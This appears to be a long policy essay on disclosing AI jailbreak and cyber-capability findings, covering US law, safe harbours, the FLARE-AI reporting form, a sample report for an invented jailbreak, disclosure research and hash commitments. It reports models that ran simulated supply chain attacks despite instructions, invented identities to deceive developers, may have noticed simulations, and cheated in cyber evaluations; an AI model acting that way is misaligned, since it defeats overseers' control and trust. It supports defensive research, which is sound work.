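The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and it lets some victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds her access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to her, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who types forbidden prompts into her own paid account is therefore probably safe under the Act. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, and a developer might argue that a classifier is a barrier she had no right to get past.

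In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from a company doesn't qualify.

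This policy is less helpful for AI research than for software research. It concerns security flaws, and lawyers could argue over whether a model's ability to write an exploit is a security flaw. It also binds only federal prosecutors, so a state could still bring charges or a company could sue. A later administration can change the policy without Congress's approval.

The other worry is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. One already exists for good-faith security research, but it covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose owner has given permission, and a hosted model runs on the developer's machines.

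Researchers asked for a separate exemption for testing the trustworthiness of AI models, and the Librarian of Congress rejected the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that most of the obstacles the researchers described, such as account bans and restrictive terms of use, didn't come from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't have removed them. This suggests that ordinary prompting may not violate section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

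Careful jailbreak research seems to be legal in most cases under US law, though no court has clearly said so. A lone academic may still drop a project because she can't risk becoming the test case.

### From a proposal to a voluntary standard

Researchers have asked developers to remove some of this uncertainty. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). They argued that developers shouldn't choose their own critics, and suggested that universities or another independent body could vet researchers, or that suspended researchers could get a proper appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

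A year later, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which covered what happens after someone finds a problem. It recommended a standard report for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a central body to pass reports on to every affected developer. It also repeated the demand for a safe harbour, since researchers who fear a ban are unlikely to report what they did.

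In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, take no legal action over that testing, and waive conflicting terms of use. The company also agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over the testing. The safe harbour covers only systems the company controls, so it doesn't protect research on another company's model.

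HackerOne's records have a field that shows whether a programme has adopted this standard, and it is blank for Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026. The field for HackerOne's earlier "gold standard" safe harbour for security research is also blank, although an older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, had that safe harbour. Anthropic may simply not have filled in the fields, so the blanks don't prove that it refused either standard. A researcher should ask Anthropic whether either one applies and keep the answer.

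### FLARE-AI, one form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, now implements the standard report from the 2025 paper. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing forms. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research nonprofit, had 53. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. Only two, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, though recipients said they needed this information to decide what was urgent.

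FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime. For a jailbreak that nobody has yet used in an attack, the answers are no, yes and no, and the system treats it as a vulnerability.

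The rest of the form depends on those answers. It has up to 30 fields, but only six are required:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the date and time

Optional fields include the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how reliably it occurs, session identifiers that let the developer find the conversation in its logs, and the reporter's plans for publication. For a flaw that attackers could use, the form also has a field for the access and resources they would need. The paper describes no field for a baseline, so a researcher reporting cyber uplift has to put the baseline comparison in the description.

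The reporter can download the report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing. She can also have FLARE-AI send it to recipients she picks from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases, through their software interfaces or official email addresses. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model she named and her other answers. The report is machine-readable, so CERT/CC, for example, can load it into its own system without retyping it.

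This could save a lot of work when a jailbreak affects five developers' models, but it could also spread a working attack to people who don't need it. The designers plan to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. A researcher should still check the proposed list of recipients and keep the technique out of the general description.

The team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from Microsoft or Amazon. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a thorough one, so most fields are optional. The team renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" after someone pointed out that the original sounded like a confession by the reporter. The team also made contact details optional.

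Security researchers then used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options in the form, which the team fixed. There is no evidence yet that developers act on the reports FLARE-AI sends them, and the paper leaves for later any tests of whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Even the paper's sample report contains an inconsistency that a recipient would need to clear up. It names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description says the researcher extracted internal data from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The report would still reach the right place because all three models belong to OpenAI. If they belonged to different companies, automatic routing could leave one company out.

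### A model report

The report below is for an invented jailbreak of an invented model, tested on a web server.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sent | 7 December 2026, to the developer's jailbreak channel |
| Summary | A jailbreak gets Example Model 3 to write working exploits for flaws in web server code. The model refuses the same requests when we ask directly. |
| Model and access | Example Model 3, version of 24 November 2026, through the developer's own programming interface with default settings. The response records show that this model answered, not a weaker fallback. Session identifiers attached. |
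| Test dates | 1 to 4 December 2026, with a time for each attempt |
| Success rate | 9 of 60 attempts, or 15% (95% confidence range about 7% to 27%), each in a new session with the same wording. We defined success beforehand as an exploit that took control of our own test server. Direct requests succeeded in 0 of 60 attempts. |
| Baseline test | 12 flaws, with up to 20 attempts and the same time limit for each. The jailbroken model exploited 7. The developer's previous model and a free open-weight model, neither of which needed a jailbreak, both exploited the same 2, which were among the 7. A scanner detected 3 flaws and wrote no exploits. |
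| Claimed uplift | Working exploits for 5 flaws that the other models and the scanner did not exploit |
| Not tested | Whether novices could use the output, other kinds of attack, defended networks, other developers' models |
| Known misuse | None |
| Already told | The web server's maintainer, today, about the one flaw that was new. That report does not mention the jailbreak. We have told nobody else. |
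| Proposed deadline | Publication on 6 January 2027, 30 days after this report. We will discuss another date if the repair needs longer. |
| Technique | Left out of this summary. We will send the prompts and transcripts through an encrypted channel of your choice. |
| Conduct | We used our own account and servers, accessed nobody else's data, and stopped after the planned attempts. |

The developer can pass this summary to its managers and lawyers, or to a government evaluator, without spreading the method. Its engineers need the method itself, and the researcher should send it as soon as she has a secure channel. If the method works 15% of the time, the engineers would need 19 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

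The baseline entry will probably cause the most argument. The developer might respond that a third model can exploit all seven flaws, which would remove the claimed uplift. The developer can make that argument quickly because the report lists the tools and the number of attempts.

Anthropic's safe harbour excludes threats and conditional disclosures, so a researcher should word any deadline as a proposed date and give her reasons. She shouldn't offer to stay quiet in exchange for a reward, or make sharing the technique conditional on a promise not to ban her. She can ask for that promise separately.

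### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

One objection to promising not to act against researchers is that a criminal could jailbreak a model, use it to prepare an attack, and claim to be a researcher if anyone notices. His prompts might look just like a researcher's, so developers might hesitate to act against him.

A legal safe harbour gives an attacker very little protection. The developer gives up only its own claims, so a company whose network the attacker broke into could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges. A lawsuit over terms of use is unlikely to deter many criminals anyway. The safe harbour also has conditions that an attacker can't easily meet. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires researchers to test only to find and report flaws, to leave other people's accounts alone, and to exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove it exists. Running an exploit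 against a stranger's server breaks those conditions, however the attacker explains it later.

Protecting researchers from account bans is riskier, because the developer could leave an attacker with access to a dangerous model. Claims of good faith are also hard to check after the event. Researchers can make this easier by telling the developer beforehand which account they will use, when and on what targets. Someone who hasn't registered then can't later pass off an attack as research, and the developer can compare a registered researcher's activity with her plan. Anthropic already does something similar in its bug bounty, where testers must use a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their HackerOne name.

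Registration excludes people who find a jailbreak by accident, and overly strict requirements can also exclude independent researchers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users models with fewer safeguards, shows how this can happen. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, individual researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply for the defensive tier, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows authorised attacks. Anthropic vets members of the least restricted tier together with the US government, and some foreign researchers would want to avoid that vetting.

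A registered researcher could also be dishonest and sell a jailbreak as well as reporting it. Registration would not prevent that, but the developer would know her name, her account and what she had asked the model, which is more than it knows about most attackers.

It seems reasonable for a developer to offer legal protection to anyone who follows the rules, registered or not, but protection from bans only to people who register. The developer should still be free to pause a registered researcher's account immediately if it sees signs of a real attack. It could promise that a person will review the pause within a few days, and that it will restore the account and saved work if the researcher kept to her plan. Someone who reports a jailbreak they found by accident could get the same review, but without guaranteed access in the meantime.

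## Does publishing a finding help attackers?

A researcher who has reported her finding usually wants to publish it as well. She might reveal a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, the fact that a model has a certain capability, or a specific unpatched flaw in a piece of software. These differ in how much they help attackers, and defenders can respond to some much faster than to others.

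### Techniques, capabilities and flaws

The researcher whose jailbroken model found an error in a web server and wrote an exploit for it might publish her prompts. Anyone with an account could then copy them without understanding why they work. The harder the technique was to find, the more effort this saves an attacker. Judging by FAR.AI's tests, a published jailbreak of Fable 5 would save far more effort than one of Grok 4.5. The developer can soon block the technique on a hosted model, but not on private copies of an open-weight one.

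A researcher might publish the fact that a model can write working exploits for web servers, but not the method. Attackers then know that the attempt is worth their time. This helps them only a little if the model is on sale, because they could have tried it themselves, and more if nobody expected the capability. Defenders have no patch to install, but they can search their own code for flaws with the same model and speed up their updates, which could take a large organisation months.

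If the researcher publishes the error in the web server, an attacker can break into any unpatched copy without using the model. The maintainer may take weeks to write a patch, and administrators may take longer to install it. On the day of publication, this is probably the most dangerous of the three disclosures. But the danger shrinks as they install the patch, while the model's capability remains for as long as people can use the model.

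Researchers can easily reveal more than one of these by accident, for example by posting a full transcript. Even the sentence "this model found a way into that web server" gives attackers a model to try and a program to try it on.

### What happened to attacks after disclosure?

The best evidence on how attackers respond to publication concerns software flaws. Two members of the team that studied patching speed also studied attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. The recordings covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers searched the traffic for known signs of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attacks on only 44.

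The team compared changes over time in attacks on published flaws and on secret flaws. They estimated that publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. Publishing a flaw together with its patch added an estimated 0.25, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures seem to contain an error. Between two of the periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds only about 0.25 attacks a day and patching a public flaw makes almost no difference. By the paper's own margins of error, neither effect would be statistically significant.

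The team also ran a regression that compares each flaw with itself at different times. In this regression, flaws received 0.11 more attacks a day after publication than while secret, and another 0.17 once a patch was out. In another model, which accounts for how long each flaw and patch had been public, publication also increased attacks, but patches for known flaws reduced them. However, this model predicts about 35 attacks a day on a flaw published a year earlier, while the average for published flaws in the data was 0.45. Publication probably attracted attacks, but the study gives little idea of how many.

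Its figures on timing are more useful. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if there was one. The team attributes the difference to attackers learning from the patch how to exploit the flaw. Honeypots mostly record attackers who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine, so the figures may not apply to an attacker targeting a particular bank.

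Some flaws reach vendors through buyers such as the Zero Day Initiative, and critics feared that information would leak along the way. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used two years of security alerts to compare these flaws with those disclosed by other routes. Flaws sold through the markets were no less likely to be exploited, but exploitation began later and there were fewer alerts overall. In a later journal version, Ransbotham and colleagues report that the markets also reduced the risk of exploitation and limited its spread. Both results could be right if market disclosure lowers the risk on any given day but attackers eventually exploit the flaw anyway.

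*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full and limited disclosure of security flaws. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a summary for MIS 9003, an information systems course at Temple University, the total volume of attacks stayed the same. Attackers were more active early on, and the flaw stopped being useful to them sooner.

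If publication mostly makes attacks happen sooner, the harm depends on how many users can protect themselves in the first few days. The same attack can hit many more unpatched machines in the first week than six months later.

None of these studies assigned flaws to a disclosure route at random, so some of the difference in attacks may come from the flaws themselves. For example, researchers might sell their most valuable flaws and post the rest. Still, two kinds of data suggest that attackers move faster when they get the details early.

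### Do AI findings call for more secrecy?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed ideas about disclosure from software security without checking whether those ideas fit AI. In 2019 OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

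Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders can do. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the result anyway or if they can't apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they wouldn't otherwise have known about the problem, if a good defence exists, and if they can put it in place cheaply.

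By these criteria, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A patch may take only weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is harder to defend against because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it would require someone to monitor private calls. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose own AI experts could have made the discovery without the publication.

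They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI laboratories, so publishing might be worthwhile even when it helps attackers on balance.

Their main argument applies less well to findings about cyberattacks. A model that writes exploits attacks software, and Shevlane and Dafoe themselves say that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale. An error in a web server is the same error whether a person or a model found it, so the usual case for publishing after a patch still holds. (Models that write convincing scam emails are closer to the cases they had in mind.)

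For jailbreaks, their criteria give reasons both for and against disclosure. The developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak centrally, which favours disclosure. But the criteria also include whether a superficial change can remove the weakness or whether it is part of how the system works. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, left Fable 5's underlying skill in place.

Their argument is strongest for capabilities. If models can find flaws quickly, thousands of organisations have to patch quickly, which may require more staff, bigger budgets and more frequent maintenance. These are social changes even though the attacks are digital. But secrecy doesn't achieve much when the model is already on sale. It could help more with an unreleased model or a capability that only an unusually skilled tester can bring out.

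Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. They suggest that a researcher ask which decision she would want the whole field to follow. Their advice is compatible with measuring uplift against a baseline, because tools that attackers already have reduce what her paper gives them, while a rival's plan to publish next month does not.

### Would attackers find it anyway?

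Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until an attacker finds it independently. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw, which security researchers call rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, uses rare records of 207 exploits that a private group built between 2002 and 2016 for flaws that had no public patch at the time. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws still in the group's stockpile, and in a typical 90-day period, 0.87%.

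Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, concluded that rediscovery was more common. They looked for duplicate reports in the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of 2,679 flaws, most of high or critical severity, more than one party had reported 340 (12.7%). The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because OpenSSL's records credit only one discoverer for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other.

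The two studies looked at different flaws. RAND's came from a group that built exploits for customers, so they may have been harder to find than the average browser bug. Herr and colleagues included all serious reported flaws, including those that were easy to find or hard to exploit. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet.

RAND's figures may also be too low because they are medians across many time periods, and when rediscovery is rare, a typical short period contains few cases or none. The median for 30 days was zero, although some flaws are surely rediscovered within a month. In a separate analysis, Ablon and Bogart estimated that half of the exploits would become public within 5.07 years, which at a constant rate is about 13% a year. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 5.76% figure, because the analysis covered only the 127 exploits with a known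 starting date and a clear status, but it is much closer to the results of Herr and colleagues.

With a constant rate, a yearly chance *p* of rediscovery gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/365) within *t* days:

| Chance within a year | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, close to RAND's estimate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20%, close to the Android figure | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
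| 90%, hypothetical | 4.3% | 17% | 43% |

People rediscovered flaws much sooner than a constant rate would suggest. Within three months, Herr and colleagues had counted duplicates for 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, more than three times what the formula gives for those programs. This is partly because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so few duplicates are counted after that. If the flaws had stayed unpatched, people would probably have kept rediscovering them, and the yearly rates would have been higher.

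A 90-day embargo looks quite safe on RAND's figures, since someone else would disclose only 1% to 2% of flaws during that time. That share would be about 20% on Android's record, and 43% if the yearly chance of someone else disclosing a flaw were 90%.

Some recent cases, such as the eleven reports of one flaw in an online shop and the failed embargo on Dirty Frag, suggest that the rediscovery rate has risen a lot. While OpenAI's model spent ten days finding 2,300 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, other contributors patched more than 100 similar ones. If all of these were among the 2,300, the rate was about 4% in ten days, or roughly 80% a year. But journalists report such cases because they are striking, and the kernel gets far more attention than most software.

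If a flaw has a 90% chance of being rediscovered within a year, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would reduce the chance of rediscovery during the embargo from 43% to 17%. The shorter embargo protects users only if the patch is ready by day 30. Otherwise, publication lets everyone learn about a flaw that had only a 17% chance of being known to somebody else. A high rediscovery rate is therefore a better argument for faster repairs than for publishing before the repair is done. It supports short deadlines mainly because vendors tend to patch faster when they have a deadline.

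### From a published flaw to a working exploit

After a maintainer publishes a flaw, an attacker still has to turn the description or the patch into an exploit. This used to take skill and often weeks. The experts in RAND's study needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw, although they finished almost a third within a week. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that AI could turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

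The two figures aren't directly comparable. RAND's experts had to make their exploits reliable enough for customers, and they sometimes put a difficult flaw aside for months. They also had no public patch to show them which code to examine. But the gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

Attackers are also using AI in real intrusions. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, November 2026) reports that Google has seen both criminals and advanced hacking groups adopt generative AI more widely. Some use frameworks in which several AI agents work together to speed up multi-stage intrusions. This is better evidence than any laboratory test that attackers find AI useful. But to learn how much sooner attacks now begin, researchers would have to compare the date each flaw was published with the date it was first attacked,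 for many flaws.

Faster exploitation changes which attackers benefit from an advisory. People who could read about a flaw but not write an exploit for it used to fall outside what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. With a capable model, many of them can now use the advisory. The most skilled attackers may gain less than before if AI already helps them find unpublished flaws.

The averages from 2002 and 2003 are therefore a poor guide to how much time defenders have today. An administrator who installs updates every two weeks is just in time if the first attack comes 16 days after a patch, but usually too late if it comes the same afternoon. Defenders can use AI to write and test patches faster, but users still have to install them.

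Slow patching also makes a published jailbreak more dangerous. If the jailbreak gets a strong model to write exploits, attackers can use it on every publicly known flaw that some users haven't patched. Publishing the same jailbreak would do less damage if people updated their software promptly.

### Measuring attacks after a finding about a model

The studies of attacks after disclosure, including the work on honeypots and vulnerability markets, all concern software flaws, so they don't show whether attacks increase after someone publishes a jailbreak or announces that a model can write exploits. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for anyone deciding whether to publish a finding about a model.

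Honeypots would have limited use here. A honeypot's owner can see which flaw an attacker tried to exploit, but not whether the attacker wrote the exploit or got it from a jailbroken model. Google had a similar problem with the criminal exploit it found in May.

A developer has better data, and could search its records for a published technique to count how many accounts tried it each day before and after publication. Comparing these counts with those for similar techniques that researchers reported privately would help separate the effect of publication from a general rise in misuse. Counting the accounts that used the technique before publication would also give a rough rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, which neither of the 2017 studies covers.

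The counts would still include curious users and researchers who only wanted to see whether the technique worked. To find out whether anyone was harmed, the developer would have to keep tracking the suspicious accounts and compare what the model wrote for them with the code that victims later found on their systems. The developer would also miss everyone running an open-weight model on their own computers.

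The Fable 5 case can't provide the missing evidence, because the model was offline when Katie Moussouris publicly described Amazon's method, and it returned with the new classifier. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for only 30 days, so to compare counts from before and after a future jailbreak is published, it would have to save the earlier counts within a month of publication.

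## What should be published, and when?

Nobody has measured how much a published jailbreak helps attackers, so each group has chosen for itself what to publish and when. The UK AI Security Institute reports how often a model succeeds at simulated attacks but not how to repeat them. Anthropic publishes cryptographic hashes of flaw reports and keeps the reports themselves secret until later. Some independent researchers post their findings the day they make them.

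### Success rates without instructions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI tested it that month. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

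The post gives the number of attempts, the computing budget and the main weaknesses of the test. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The post includes no prompts, transcripts or exploits. An attacker learns that the model is worth trying, which Anthropic had already announced. Readers can work out how uncertain the result is, since with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

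In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI examined whether a model would attack targets that its instructions had put off limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a simulated supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. UK AISI ran the tests with the cyber classifiers off, and warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The public learned what kinds of things Astra did, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, but got no working code.

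Percentages alone are less useful than counts. These percentages would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each, but 29.2% could also mean 7 successes in 24 runs, and chance could affect the result much more in the smaller sample.

Success rates can also hide mistakes in the test. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than intended. UK AISI disclosed this itself, and nobody outside could have discovered it from the scores. In July, UK AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to read the transcript to know whether a particular success was genuine.

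Still, defenders can do a lot with a summary. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to patch within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which they can do without seeing an exploit. The scores are probably a minimum, though. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes UK AISI as saying the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog".

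Private evaluators publish in a similar form. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges against real systems rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and that neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category.

It is unclear how much say developers have over these reports. UK AISI didn't mention in its April post whether Anthropic read the post in advance or could ask for changes, and it doesn't seem to have published general terms for such reviews. A review before publication is sensible, since the developer may spot a factual error or a detail that would help attackers. But readers should know whether the developer could also delay or remove a bad result. UK AISI could settle this by giving every developer the same fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and stating in each report which changes the developer requested.

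Sometimes the developer writes the account. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result, but readers of such accounts still have to trust the developer to include any others.

### How a hash can date a secret

In April, Anthropic wanted to show that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, but more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained a few patched flaws in full, including a 27-year-old error that let attackers crash computers running OpenBSD. They described others without naming the software. They also published hashes of 15 of the documents they were withholding and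 promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The version that Carlini and colleagues used, SHA-3-224, produces 56 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The researcher who found an error in a web server could use it like this:

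1. She writes her report, saves the file and computes its hash.
2. She posts the hash somewhere public that records the date and doesn't let her change it later.
3. The maintainer patches the web server, and she publishes the report.
4. Anyone can now compute the hash of the published report. If it matches the one she posted, the report existed, word for word, on the earlier date.

This works because there is no practical way to work backwards from the code to the report. The researcher also can't swap in a better report later, because she would need two different reports with the same code. Finding such a pair would take roughly 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make.

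The method is weak when the secret is short. If she hashed only the sentence "there is an error in the login page", an attacker could hash thousands of similar sentences and look for a match. A long report is very hard to guess. If the report is short, she can add a random string before hashing it, then reveal the string along with the text.

A hash is limited evidence that a researcher has found a flaw. Carlini and colleagues point out that the hidden files could be empty. Even after the researcher reveals her report, the match shows only that she had it when she posted the hash. Other people still have to test whether the flaw is real, and the hash can't show whether she or a model found it. She could also post hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

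Anthropic's public ledger of hashes makes that last trick harder. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and it marks entries it has withdrawn. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows its severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic adds the name of the software and normally the document that was hashed. That document contains a second hash, computed from the exploit, so Anthropic can publish the document while withholding the exploit and still prove later which exploit it had.

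The dates are less reliable. Anthropic (2026) says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Independent proof of the date requires a copy of the page that someone outside Anthropic saved at the time.

By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%.

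### Two claims posted at once

Shortly after Fable 5's release in June, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic then reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce really dangerous content.

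Anthropic's explanation is plausible, particularly because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a user can easily mistake one model's answer for the other's. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and only Anthropic could search the usage records. Amazon's researchers had found their bypass at about the same time, so Anthropic's review either missed their tests or didn't count the output as dangerous.

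The claim spread anyway. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote on his widely read security blog that someone had already bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, and a comment under the post credited Pliny. Screenshots are easy to share, but they don't show which model answered or how many attempts failed.

On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned from suspension, independent researcher Alec Armbruster claimed that the model still helped plan cyberattacks. *Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he used simple prompting to get a detailed plan for taking over internet-connected devices through known weaknesses. He said the model behaved much as it had before the suspension, and that GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 either refused comparable requests or failed to complete them. When Sharma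 wrote, nobody had independently confirmed the results and Anthropic hadn't responded publicly.

Armbruster's comparison with other models makes his claim more useful than a set of screenshots. If Opus 4.8 did refuse, the plan probably came from Fable 5 rather than its fallback. But he compared only what the models were willing to do, which doesn't establish uplift. Criminals were taking over devices with factory-set passwords years before language models could help them. The dates are also confusing. Sharma writes that Armbruster first got such help "weeks before the suspension", but Fable 5 had been public for only three days at the time of the suspension. Unless Armbruster had early access, one of those dates is wrong.

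The advantage of posting at once was that Armbruster raised a doubt about the new safeguards on the day they went live, and Anthropic couldn't have suppressed it. He could have kept this advantage without revealing the method, by publishing the number of attempts and the exact model version and sending Anthropic the session identifiers. Anthropic could then have found the conversations in its records and published what it found.

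### Who needs which details?

A researcher doesn't have to choose between posting everything and posting nothing. She can release the same finding in four forms:

| Release | What it contains | What its reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the public | Model version, test dates, attempts and successes, baseline results, limits of the tests, hashes of the withheld documents | Whether the conclusion follows from the numbers, and later whether anyone has altered the documents |
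| Method for vetted reviewers | Prompts, settings, test tasks and scoring rules | Whether the technique works, how often, and whether weaker models do as well without it |
| Full transcript for the developer | Every exchange, including failures, with session identifiers | Which model answered, which safeguard failed, and whether other accounts have used the technique |
| Flaw details for the maintainer | Affected version, location of the error, steps to trigger it, and the exploit if the maintainer needs it | Whether the flaw is real and whether the patch removes it |

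The researcher should hash each document separately. If one hash covered everything, the maintainer would have to see the jailbreak to check the flaw report, and the reviewers would have to see the unpatched flaw to check the method.

The reviewers matter most to the public because only they can check the central claim without having a product to defend. They need access to the right version of the model and permission to run the tests. They should be free to publish their verdict, including the number of attempts, even if the developer dislikes it. The researcher and the developer should choose them together, or let a coordinator choose. In June, Anthropic picked Katie Moussouris to see Amazon's paper, which gave critics an easy reason to dismiss what she said.

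### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The best argument for withholding details is that a researcher can publish them later but can't take them back once they are public. Based on Anthropic's ledger, if the company published everything tomorrow, attackers would get details of up to 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch, and maintainers would have no more time to fix them.

Leaving out the code may not be enough either. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. Researchers have to ask the same question about the cyber techniques they describe, because an attacker with a good model may need only an outline to reproduce one.

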